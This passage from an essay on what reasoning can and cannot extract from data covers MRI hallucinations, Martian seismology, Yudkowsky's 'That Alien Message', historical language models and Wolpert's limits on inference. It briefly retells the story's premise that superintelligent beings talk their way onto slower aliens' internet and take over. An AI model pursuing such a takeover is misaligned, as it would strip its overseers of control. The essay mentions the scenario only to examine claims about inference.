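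*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of software that reconstructs brain images from accelerated MRI scans. Image quality matched or exceeded that of standard scans in 95.7% of the sequences, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts. In two patients, artifacts in the temporal lobes looked like possible signs of disease, although other images from the same examinations showed no lesions there. The test shows that an image can look better and be less accurate, but its figures don't separate invented detail from other kinds of artifact, so they can't show how much of the problem came from missing measurements.

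Iagaru and colleagues also prove limits that apply to any reconstruction program. They start from the feasible set, which contains every realistic image that fits a given measurement within the noise. For any two images in this set, a program that outputs a single image must be wrong by at least half the distance between them in one of the two cases. The same reasoning applies to the core of Mars. If its radius could be anything from 1,356 to 1,830 kilometres, the safest single answer is 1,593, which could be wrong by up to 237 kilometres, and any other answer could be wrong by more.

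Iagaru and colleagues show that checking a finished image against the measurements fails to catch false detail when the program's images already fit the data. Any false detail such a program adds would change the readings by no more than twice the noise level, which leaves almost nothing for the check to detect. They also prove that a program will invent detail for some true images if its images fit the data and it gives a narrow range of answers where the feasible set is wide. This holds for every possible method because it depends only on the measurements and on which images are realistic, so the remedy is to measure something else.

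A program could also avoid inventing detail by reporting the whole range of images that fit the measurements. Its answer would be vague but not wrong. Some existing tools try to do this by generating many such images and treating the places where they differ as uncertain. Iagaru and colleagues warn that if the generated images are unrealistic, the uncertainty estimates may also be wrong, and false detail may look certain.

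A learned prior can also erase real features. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to reconstruct pictures made of ellipses. When researchers gave it measurements of a picture that also contained a bird and a logo, the network washed out the new detail completely and distorted the ellipse just above it. A network trained only on rocks on Earth might similarly erase or distort an unfamiliar feature of Mars.

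### When the data do hold the answer

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the data-processing inequality is a good guide to what computing can achieve. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of chess and no human games, and learned to play better than any human by playing against itself. According to classical information theory, it learned almost nothing, because the result followed from the rules and a short learning algorithm. Finzi and colleagues object that the theory treats everything that follows from the data as already known, which would be true only for an observer with unlimited computing power.

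They propose a different measure, epiplexity, for how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. In one experiment, they took random strings of 32 bits and scrambled each with four steps of a simple rule. They then hid some of the original bits and trained a language model to predict the scrambled string from the remaining ones. To do this well, the model had to work out the hidden bits as it went along, which took exponentially more computing as the number of hidden bits grew. The data contained the answer, but only a model with enough computing power could extract it.

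The chess example suggests that computing can be useful without new data, but it doesn't affect the argument about non-uniqueness. The best move in a chess position follows from the rules, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would know it without playing a game. On Mars, if a wet structure and a dry one both fit all the existing data, no amount of reasoning from those data will determine which is there. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) likewise explains that processing can make hidden structure usable for a limited observer but doesn't increase the total information.

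A more serious objection is that the data may settle the answer after all. The data-processing inequality doesn't determine how much information D contains about X. I(X; D) could be 0.12 bits or all the information needed, and the only way to find out is to study the particular case.

Even gravity measurements sometimes allow only one answer. Yurtsever and colleagues show that they determine a body's shape if its density depends in a known way on the distance from the centre of mass and every straight line through that centre crosses the surface exactly twice. Their detailed proof covers bodies that are nearly spherical, as most planets are. *Level-set physics-informed neural networks for domain inverse problems of gravimetry* (2026) relies on similar conditions, including one for bodies of constant density. In the example of the two buried balls, a geologist who knew that the extra density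 was 500 kilograms per cubic metre could conclude that the radius was 100 metres. But she would need other evidence for the density, because the gravity survey could not determine it.

Finding two structures that fit everything known and give different answers proves that the data leave a question open. Failing to find a second structure doesn't guarantee that none exists. For example, Iagaru and colleagues estimate the size of a feasible set by searching a finite collection of images for those that fit, and searching a larger collection can increase the estimate but never reduce it.

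InSight's recordings of the Martian mid-crust fit wet rock, but they also fit dry rock with clay or calcite in its pores. If laboratory measurements on Earth ruled out every dry alternative, the existing recordings would be enough to show that the rock is wet.

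## How much more could a better reasoner draw from the same data?

Scientists rarely get everything out of their data. For more than half a century, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's laws predict, and some thought an undiscovered planet was the cause. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the extra drift with general relativity, his theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, without new observations of Mercury. A superintelligence might likewise find far more in InSight's recordings than anyone has yet, perhaps enough to tell wet rock from dry.

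### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made the best-known case for this in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second, in what looks like a code. The flickering stops after six or seven weeks, having transmitted 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. Scientists arrange the bits into a grid and, after studying it for ten years, think it is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern in which each cell changes according to a fixed rule.

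Then a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the automaton theories predict. By the fifth grid, the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will receive. The grids turn out to be frames sent by aliens who live far more slowly than humans and are not very bright. The humans eventually talk their way onto the aliens' internet and take over.

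The humans in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". He adds that it might do so from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

Yudkowsky accepts that data can teach only so much, since each new bit can eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. Even under this limit, a hypothesis that starts at one in a billion needs only about 30 bits of favorable evidence to reach even odds, and a single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds more than 7 million bits. Most of those bits repeat their neighbours or have nothing to do with gravity, and he agrees that such bits don't count. So his claim depends on how many of the 7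 million are relevant to gravity.

In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined what the pixels could show. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near the middle of its image move farther than points near the edge, which suggests that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. Two frames give a speed, and a third shows whether the speed is changing. Further frames soon add very little, because they only confirm that the acceleration is constant.

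It is much harder to get from "the apple accelerates downwards" to "masses attract each other". Under Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of

F = Gm₁m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

where G is the gravitational constant. Dividing by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, so in ten seconds each apple would move a little over a billionth of a metre. (The figure in titotal's post is about ten times smaller because it leaves out the division, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) If each pixel covers a millimetre, the movement is about a millionth of a pixel.

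A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than that. Averaging over many videos might not help, because two apples side by side change the flow of air between them, which could push them together every time.

The video shows two apples falling side by side with no sign of attraction between them. To explain this with Newton's law, the system would have to assume an object outside the picture about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in it. Other explanations need no such object. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship.

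Even if the system guessed that there was a planet below the picture, it could not tell how the planet's pull changes with distance. One metre higher up, gravity is weaker by about 3 parts in 10 million under an inverse-square law and by about 5 parts in 10 million under an inverse-cube law. No webcam could detect either change. At the Earth's surface, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by about one part in a billion. Physicists told them apart using Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight that passes close to the sun, which is 1.75 arcseconds (about a two-thousandth of a degree).

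In the same post, titotal asks readers to think about how a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass. Near the end, titotal reveals that both pictures are computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. A world without either law could therefore produce exactly those pixels.

### Raising a hypothesis and establishing it

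Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that he said only that the system would be considering general relativity, not that the frames would establish it. The post already rejects this defense because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations. But unlike the monkey, a system that lists a theory and assigns it a probability can work out what the theory predicts and where to test those predictions.

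Some of the other objections also have good answers. General relativity looks complicated to people who find flat space obvious, but a mind as familiar with curved space as with flat space might find Einstein's equation short and natural. Being hard to simulate on a computer doesn't make the theory complicated. An inverse-square law is also an obvious guess in three dimensions, because anything that spreads out evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. And a system has no reason to assume that nothing exists outside the picture.

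The claim that the system could learn physics from the light in the frames is less convincing. Einstein did arrive at relativity partly by thinking about light, and an apple with drops of water on it shows shadows, reflections and refraction. But a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, too few to reconstruct its spectrum.

All this makes it plausible that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, but the frames still wouldn't favor that theory over Newton's, because both predict the same pixels. Suppose the system initially gives Newton's theory one chance in a thousand and Einstein's one in a million, and the frames then rule out 99% of everything else. Newton's theory rises to about 9% and Einstein's to about 0.009%, so Newton's is still a thousand times more probable, as it was before the system saw the apple. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore mostly about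 how much mathematics a superintelligence could think up, and only slightly about how much it could learn from a video.

His own story fits this reading. The cleverest people on Earth spent ten years studying the first grid but could not choose between their two theories until they received another 128 bits of data.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simpler example of the limit. The author reports having three siblings, the first male and the second female. No conceivable superintelligence could work out the sex of the third from this information. The author's Facebook photos might settle it, but those would be more data.

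The essay calls everything that follows from a set of data its "maximum inference", and argues that real reasoners will never come close to it. One of its examples is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. A map contains the answer, but 200 cities have about 10³⁷² possible routes, far too many for any computer to try one by one. However, mathematicians have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities by using methods that rule out vast numbers of routes at once, so the example is less discouraging than the essay suggests.

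The essay is more persuasive on how a system could recognise gravity so quickly. Shortcuts in reasoning come from knowledge the system has already acquired, so a system that identified gravity from three frames would probably have learned about gravity in training.

### What people had missed in InSight's data

InSight's archive provides an example of better analysis of the same data. Seismologists first found marsquakes by searching the recordings by eye, because wind noise often hides the signals and standard detection software works poorly with a single station. In 2022 a team trained a neural network to separate marsquakes from noise. There were too few real marsquakes to train it on, so the researchers simulated some and added them to noise that InSight had recorded. They ran the network on more than 1,000 Martian days of data.

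The neural network found all the clear marsquakes in the existing catalogue and most of the unclear ones. It also found nearly 800 that people had missed, raising the total by about 60%, to 2,079. The team checked the new detections by hand, and most were faint. The network may have missed others, because it learned from simulations of what its designers expected a marsquake to look like.

*Revisiting Martian seismicity with deep learning-based denoising* (2024) used a similar technique to remove noise from the recordings of 98 low-frequency marsquakes. In tests, the technique worked about as well as carefully tuned filters on strong signals and clearly better on weak ones.

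JPL's *NASA’s InSight Finds Marsquakes From Meteoroids Go Deeper Than Expected* (2025) describes how another team used AI to search tens of thousands of photographs taken from orbit for the dark blast marks around new craters. With its help, the researchers found 123 fresh craters within about 3,000 kilometres of InSight, 49 of which might match marsquakes in the seismic data. Imperial College London's *Ka-boom! AI reveals meteoroid impacts are making Mars shake* reports that impacts are about twice as frequent as earlier surveys of orbital images had suggested.

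One of the craters, 21.5 metres across, was 1,640 kilometres from the lander, much farther than the researchers had expected from the strength of the shaking. They concluded that the waves had taken a more direct path through the mantle. They had previously thought that most such energy stayed in the crust, so InSight's team now has to revise its models of the planet's interior. Valentin Bickel, a member of the team, told JPL that the program was "not quite as good as a human" but extremely fast.

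These results show that people had missed a lot of information in the data, which is good evidence for Yudkowsky's general point. They don't settle whether the rock under InSight is wet. Additional marsquakes might give better estimates of wave speeds in the mid-crust and rule out some of the dry candidates, but not any that would produce the same readings as wet rock. The discovery about the mantle didn't require launching anything new, but it did depend on photographs as well as InSight's seismic recordings.

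### Could an AI have discovered relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether an AI can make a great discovery from existing knowledge. He asks whether a model trained only on information up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers have to train a new model on old texts for this because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

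In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model they know of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late for a test on relativity but would allow tests on later inventions such as xerography. The researchers repeat Hassabis's question and report no discovery of that kind.

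They did test whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program in Python, which appeared some sixty years later. After seeing a few examples, the models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, talkie received a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

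If such a model rediscovered something, it would be hard to rule out that its training data already described the discovery. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany, so text from after its cutoff date must have got into its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models generally seemed to lack information about events after their cutoff dates, but the paper warns that the test can't rule out leaks.

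A failure would also be hard to interpret, because old books have to go through text-recognition software, which makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on raw scanned text reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900, a smaller model, is closer to a test on physics. The standard version was trained on some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a version trained without it. Hla trained another version, described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, to reason about observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. But someone with modern knowledge picked out those observations, and noticing which ones matter is a large part of the discovery.

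Astronomy provides a weaker hint. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), a very small model trained on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe occasionally wrote fragments close to the idea that the Earth moves. But it did this more often before that training than after, and the paper doesn't claim that the model could reason its way to a sun-centred system.

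In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that today's language models could not have discovered general relativity. There was very little data to learn from. Experiments had confirmed one of the key facts behind Newton's account of falling bodies to about one part in a billion, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. According to Zahavy, Einstein made progress by imagining someone falling from a roof and realising that the person would not feel gravity. Zahavy thinks a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly work out the theory, but could not invent those assumptions without experience of the physical world. He suggests that AI systems might learn to invent such assumptions in realistic simulations where they can act and see what happens.

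This is a position paper without experiments, so its claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a leap remains a conjecture. Even if the claim is true, it applies only to language models, not to superintelligence in general. The history Zahavy recounts supports Yudkowsky's view, because an exceptional reasoner found a much better theory when almost nothing in the data suggested that one was needed. But Einstein had far more to go on than three frames of an apple, including Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, precise measurements of the speed of light and centuries of astronomy.

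### Theorems, enzymes and rocks

A better reasoner has the most to gain in mathematics, where the answers follow from axioms. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody has independently verified the whole collection, and OpenAI says that results without such proofs could contain errors. But checking them requires no telescope or laboratory, because the axioms and the proof contain all the information needed.

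Biology differs from mathematics because no set of axioms implies which enzymes evolution has produced, so someone has to observe them. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, its work supplied some of the crucial information, however much Claude's reasoning added.

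The question of water under InSight resembles both in part. The type of rock down there is contingent, like the enzymes. But the speed of seismic waves through a given mixture of rock, clay and water follows from the laws of physics, even if the calculation is too hard for anyone today. A superintelligence might do that calculation for every plausible mixture and find out whether the dry ones fit InSight's recordings.

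### Choosing what to measure next

If some dry mixtures still fit, the system could look for new data, and intelligence can greatly reduce the number of measurements it needs. With 1,024 equally likely structures under a landing site, as in the earlier example, testing them one at a time would take about 512 tests on average. If the system could find measurements that each ruled out half of the remaining structures, it would need ten.

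Before making a measurement, a system can calculate how much information to expect from it. The invented reading from earlier, which wet rock produces 80% of the time and dry rock 40%, gives 0.12 bits on average. A reading that wet rock produces 90% of the time and dry rock 10% gives 0.53 bits. The best measurements are therefore those for which the remaining hypotheses predict the most different results. For example, salty water conducts electricity much better than calcite, so measuring the conductivity of the deep crust might distinguish the two where seismic waves do not.

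A hypothesis can be very useful long before there is evidence for it, because researchers can work out which observations would test it. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice the value calculated from Newton's theory. Astronomers who had both predictions knew to photograph the stars around the sun during an eclipse, and in 1919 they did. If a superintelligence thought of general relativity while watching an apple fall, it would know to do the same. Writing about AI and science, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha makes the related point that real research includes choosing experiments as well as analysing data.

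The choice can only be as good as the list of hypotheses behind it, as the failure of InSight's heat probe showed.

Measuring also takes equipment and time. To detect the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a ball weighing about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out air currents. Sometimes an existing instrument is enough, as when engineers rolled an orbiter to improve its radar's view of the ground under the south polar ice. A new lander takes much longer. Good opportunities to launch to Mars come about every 26 months, and InSight took more than six months to get there. Even after it landed, no marsquake occurred in the right place to make the planet's centre easier to study.

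A superintelligence might speed some of this up. It could design the instruments faster, and instead of waiting for a well-placed marsquake, it could crash a spacecraft into the planet at a chosen spot, as NASA did on the Moon during the Apollo programme. But it would still have to wait for the spacecraft to reach Mars.

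## Are there facts that no observer could ever learn?

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could hope to work out the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars, but would never find a way to study what the stars are made of. He expected their temperatures to remain unknown too. His reason, quoted in AIP's *Comte's Bad Prediction*, was that people can investigate the stars only through "simple visual observations".

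The strong reading of the Mars argument is a claim of the same kind. It says that no AI could ever learn whether the deep rock is wet, which is true only if no observation could reveal it. Comte's example shows how easily people mistake a fact that no one has observed for one that no one could ever observe.

Comte was right that astronomers had only starlight to go on, but he underestimated how much they could learn from it. Each chemical element absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths, which leaves dark lines in a star's spectrum. Hearnshaw (2010) points out in *Auguste Comte's Blunder* that Joseph Fraunhofer had described such lines in the light of the sun and a few bright stars by 1823, and that Comte had evidently not read him. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff deduced that the sun contains sodium, because two dark lines in its spectrum matched the bright lines that sodium produces in the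 laboratory. By 1861 he had added iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium. William Huggins and William Miller described the spectra of about 50 stars in 1864 and reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, although four of those were mistakes.

Finding how much of each element a star contains took much longer, because it required a theory of the atom. In 1925 Cecilia Payne estimated the relative amounts of 18 elements in the stars and found that hydrogen and helium predominate, a result she doubted. Hearnshaw estimates that getting from Comte to reliable quantities took about a century.

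The light that proved Comte wrong was already reaching Paris when he wrote, but astronomers lacked the laboratory work needed to interpret its dark lines. So when people call a fact unobservable, they often mean only that it can't be observed with the instruments and theories of their day. To show that a fact is strictly unobservable, someone has to explain what would block every possible measurement, including those nobody has invented yet.

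### Light that never arrives

Distance is the most convincing obstacle. Light from a faraway galaxy has to cross expanding space, and the expansion is speeding up. In the standard model of cosmology, light that leaves a galaxy today will never reach Earth if the galaxy is now beyond the cosmic event horizon, which is about 16.5 billion light years away.

Telescopes can see matter that is now up to about 46 billion light years away, but only by the light it gave off long ago, when it was closer. By volume, about 95% of the observable universe lies beyond the event horizon, the distance past which light given off today will never reach Earth. Astronomers can photograph a galaxy there as it was billions of years ago, but they will never find out whether one of its stars explodes today, even with a better telescope.

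Even this fact is unobservable only to some observers. Someone living in that galaxy could watch the explosion. A spacecraft that left Earth today at almost the speed of light, heading for a galaxy 25 billion light years away, could meet the light from the explosion about halfway, though it could never send a report back to Earth. The horizon also depends on the theory that the expansion of the universe will keep speeding up. If it stopped speeding up, some of the light might reach Earth.

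A forecaster on Earth loses little by not knowing such facts. No influence travels faster than light, so an explosion whose light never arrives here cannot affect anything here.

### Traces that have gone

Facts about the past are a different problem because an observer has to rely on whatever traces remain. In *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, the philosopher Carol Cleland is optimistic about this because of what David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually leaves far more traces than anyone needs to infer that it happened. If a baseball breaks a window, a few splinters of glass are enough to show that the window broke, and a splinter may survive under the fridge after someone has swept the floor. Predicting the break would have been harder, because it depended on the throw, the wind and whether anyone caught the ball.

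SERC's *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences* describes how scientists use this abundance. They list rival explanations of the traces they have and search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. Geologists did this for the extinction that killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. They found evidence of an impact in a layer of iridium, which is rare in the Earth's crust but common in meteorites, and in grains of quartz that only an enormous shock could have deformed.

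Derek Turner, another philosopher, replied in 2005 that nature also destroys traces. Bodies rot, footprints wash away and craters erode. Sometimes scientists understand the destruction well enough to conclude that the evidence for choosing between two accounts of the past is permanently lost. Turner's example was the colour of dinosaurs, because no pigment seemed able to survive fossilisation.

Five years later, researchers worked out the colouring of *Sinosauropteryx*, a small feathered dinosaur that lived about 126 million years ago. Its feathers contained microscopic packets of pigment, whose shape depends on the colour, and some of the packets had fossilised. Turner later accepted that his example had failed, much as Comte's had.

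Turner's general point still holds, because it is always possible to ask for more detail. The fossils show that the tail had dark stripes. They may not show whether a particular animal's stripes faded as it aged, and almost certainly nothing shows which way it was facing at noon a week before it died. A splinter of glass shows that the window broke, but not which of two children threw the ball. Cleland's optimism is reasonable for large events and broad questions, and Turner's pessimism is reasonable for small details.

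These details may not be gone in principle. If the laws of nature work equally well backwards and forwards, as Laplace assumed, two different pasts can never lead to exactly the same present. Everything about the dinosaur would then make some difference to the world today, but that difference would be scattered among the motions of countless molecules. Some of it would have left Earth. Sunlight that bounced off the animal into space is now about 126 million light years away, and no spacecraft can overtake it. No observer who has to collect the evidence could work out which way the dinosaur was facing, although Laplace's intelligence could.

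It may be impossible for anyone to learn whether the rock under the InSight lander was wet on one particular day three billion years ago. A borehole could show whether the rock is wet now, and its minerals might show that it was wet at some time in the past.

### Questions with no general method

Some problems have no general solution even when no information is missing. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

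The proof starts by supposing that someone has written a program, Checker, that always correctly predicts whether a given program will stop on a given input. A second programmer could then write Contrary, which takes the code of any program, uses Checker to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input, and then does the opposite. The programmer now gives Contrary its own code. If Checker predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if Checker predicts that it will run forever, it stops. Checker is wrong either way, so no program can always make this prediction correctly.

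Turing's result rules out a single method for determining whether any given program will stop, but it doesn't identify a program whose behaviour nobody could ever determine. For example, a short program could test the even numbers above 2 in order and stop if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians don't know whether this program would ever stop, but a proof might settle the question.

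The result also applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so a program running on it without outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, anyone could find out which by waiting, but the wait may be far too long in practice, because even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe.

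The obstacle to knowing what lies under the surface of Mars is a missing measurement, so the halting problem isn't directly relevant. But Turing's trick of making a system do the opposite of what a predictor says it will do also works outside mathematics.

### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert, a computer scientist trained in physics, applied it to anything that observes, predicts or remembers. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) begins with the set U of all the histories that the universe could have under its laws, each covering the whole of time. The actual history, u, is one member of U. It determines everything that happens, including the state of any instrument, computer or brain at any moment.

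Wolpert describes an inference device by two functions of u. The setup, X(u), is how someone has prepared the device, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion, Y(u), is its answer, which must be yes or no. A third function, Γ(u), stands for the fact in question, such as whether the sky is cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ could have, there is a setup x such that

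in every history with X(u) = x, the conclusion Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ

So for each question of the form "Is it γ?", there must be a way to prepare the device that guarantees a correct answer.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a miniature example with only three possible histories. With a question about rock in place of his symbols, it looks like this:

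| History | Setup | Conclusion | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Is it wet?" | yes | wet |
| b | "Is it dry?" | no | wet |
| c | "Is it wet?" | no | dry |

The device is right in all three histories, so it infers whether the rock is wet. It could have answered without looking in history b, because that is the only history in which anyone asks whether the rock is dry, and the rock is wet there. The definition is deliberately lenient and counts even answers that are right by accident, so any device that fails this test would also fail a stricter one.

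Every device does fail it for at least one fact, which is its own conclusion. To infer that, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your conclusion no?" If it concludes "yes", then its conclusion is not "no", so it is wrong. If it concludes "no", the correct answer was "yes", so it is wrong again. Writing 1 for yes and −1 for no, the device would need

Y(u) = −Y(u)

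and no history satisfies this.

The question can be worded so that it seems unrelated to the device. Suppose the universe is deterministic both forward and backward in time, and someone asks Laplace's demon a question at ten in the morning that it must answer by eleven. Take every state the universe could be in at eleven with the demon thinking "yes", and use the laws of physics to work out what each state will become by noon. Call the set of these noon states V. The question is whether the universe will be outside V at noon.

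This seems to be a question about the positions and speeds of particles at noon. But if the demon thinks "yes" at eleven, the universe will be inside V at noon, and if it thinks "no", the universe will be outside. The demon can't answer correctly, even if it knows the state of every particle at ten and has unlimited time to calculate.

Wolpert's first result is that no device can infer every fact about the universe that contains it. Adding a second demon to answer the question that the first cannot answer does not remove this limit. The two demons, with any overseer that chooses between them, would form one larger device, and there would be a question that this device could not answer either.

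The second result concerns two independent devices, which Wolpert calls Bob and Alice. Independent means that any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. Suppose each could infer the other's conclusion. Then Bob would have a setup for the question "Is Alice's conclusion yes?" that guarantees his conclusion matches hers. Alice would have a setup for "Is Bob's conclusion no?" that guarantees hers is the opposite of his. Because the devices are independent, both setups occur together in some possible history, and there the two conclusions would have to be both the same and opposite. So at most one of the devices can infer the other. In any group of independent devices, at most one can infer all the rest.

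### Why more computing would not help

Neither proof depends on how a device reaches its conclusion or on the laws of physics. The same contradiction arises for a pocket calculator and for a machine that solves the halting problem instantly. Wolpert's results hold even in a universe with only a handful of possible states, no quantum randomness and no chaos, the rapid growth of tiny errors in the starting state that makes many systems hard to predict.

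More time or information would not help the device. It fails even if it gives its conclusion after the event, as a memory rather than a prediction, or has the correct answer in its program from the start. It fails because its conclusion is part of the world it has to describe, and the question makes the correct answer depend on that conclusion.

Josef Rukavicka reaches a similar result in a one-page argument about a person who hears a forecast of their own behavior and does the opposite. *Laplace's Demon* (2014) objects that this argument assumes the forecast is fast enough to be useful and the person is free to defy it. Wolpert's proof does not depend on either assumption.

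### What the theorem leaves within reach

Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says it "always seemed pretty obvious" that being part of the universe limits what you can predict about it. He doubts Laplace would have disagreed, but thinks spelling out such ideas formally is often useful. Wolpert himself calls some of the proofs "almost trivial" and says the interest lies in what they imply.

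Wolpert proves that for each device there is some fact it can't infer, though a different device may be able to infer that fact. Scientific American overstates this result when it says he proves that there are quantities no device in the universe can ascertain. The theorem also doesn't show that any law of nature must stay hidden, because it concerns only facts that differ from one history in U to another, and all those histories obey the same laws. The physicist Philippe Binder therefore goes too far when he suggests in the same article that physicists looking for unified laws can hope only for a "theory of almost everything".

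Aaronson's criticism is more justified against the first result than the second. People seldom need the answer to a question rigged to defeat a particular device. Predicting another predictor's conclusions is a more ordinary task, and two rival trading firms might well want their computers to predict each other's. Even so, Wolpert rules out only a guarantee that both will succeed under every setup, so both could still be right most of the time.

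In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) find limits on what observers can learn that don't depend on a rigged question. Their toy universe is deterministic and contains only classical particles, each with a position and a momentum. Observers are also made of particles, and they learn about an object by interacting with it. If an observer can read its own state completely but has only partial information about the initial state of its measuring equipment, it can learn at most half of the object's variables, such as its position but not its momentum. This limit resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although nothing in the model is quantum. Gonda and colleagues also find that observers face tighter limits when predicting the future than when inferring the past.

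An earlier paper on the same model, *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024), explains why the observer can't get around this limit by measuring its own equipment first. A measurement disturbs what it measures by an amount that depends on the instrument's starting momentum. A second instrument could measure the momentum of the first, but then its own momentum would be unknown, and the same would be true of a third instrument used to measure the second.

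These limits would matter to an observer who wanted to know the exact state of every particle, as Laplace's intelligence does, but they matter much less for learning what lies under the surface of Mars. The positions of the atoms, which are half of the variables, would be more than enough to show whether there is water in the rock, without any of their momenta.

Wolpert's theorem doesn't rule out learning whether the rock under InSight is wet either. Whether it is wet does not depend on what anyone concludes, so a device's answer can't make itself wrong. Wolpert also proves that for any single fact that could have been otherwise, some inference device can infer it. But a device here is just a pair of mathematical functions, and the proof doesn't show how to build one. The better evidence that we could learn about this rock is that engineers know roughly how to build a drill that would reach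 it.

### Any spot on Mars, but not every spot

None of these obstacles prevents an observer from learning about the water 15 kilometres under InSight. Light from Mars reaches Earth in 3 to 22 minutes, so Mars is not beyond a horizon, and the question is about the present rather than a lost past. A sample would also not have the ambiguity of the seismic readings.

A depth of 15 kilometres on Mars is not prohibitive for drilling. Gravity is weaker there, so the pressure from the rock is about the same as at 5 or 6 kilometres on Earth, and the Kola borehole went twice that deep. Getting a drilling rig to Mars and keeping it running would be much harder than withstanding the pressure. Drilling might also disturb what it was meant to measure. For example, water used to cool the drill could mix with the planet's own water, but the crew could use a different fluid or add a tracer to tell the two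 apart.

The top 15 kilometres of Mars contain about 2.2 billion cubic kilometres of rock. A machine that dug out and examined one cubic metre every second would need nearly 70 billion years to examine it all, about five times the age of the universe. A million such machines could finish in 70,000 years, but they would destroy the structure they were studying, so their records would show only what used to lie under the surface. Even a single hole to the core, some 1,700 kilometres down, looks impossible, because no known material could hold it open.

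A system could therefore find out what lies at a particular spot in the Martian crust by sampling it. It would still have to choose which spots to sample and infer what lies between them.

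## How far ahead can a physical system be predicted?

If a geologist slightly misjudges how much water is in the rock under InSight, her error will be the same size next month. In weather forecasting, a small error about today's conditions can become a large one about next week's. Systems differ a lot in how fast they magnify errors. Eclipse forecasts stay accurate for centuries, but no meteorologist can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next spring.

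### Errors that double

A system is chaotic if two nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different ones, even when the laws of motion leave nothing to chance. While the difference is still small, it grows roughly as

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

In a forecast, δ₀ is the error in the starting state and δ(t) is the error after time t. The Lyapunov exponent λ sets how fast the error grows, and a positive λ means chaos.

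Suppose the forecast stays useful until its error reaches some size Δ. If that happens at time T, then Δ = δ₀e^(λT). Dividing by δ₀ and taking the logarithm gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

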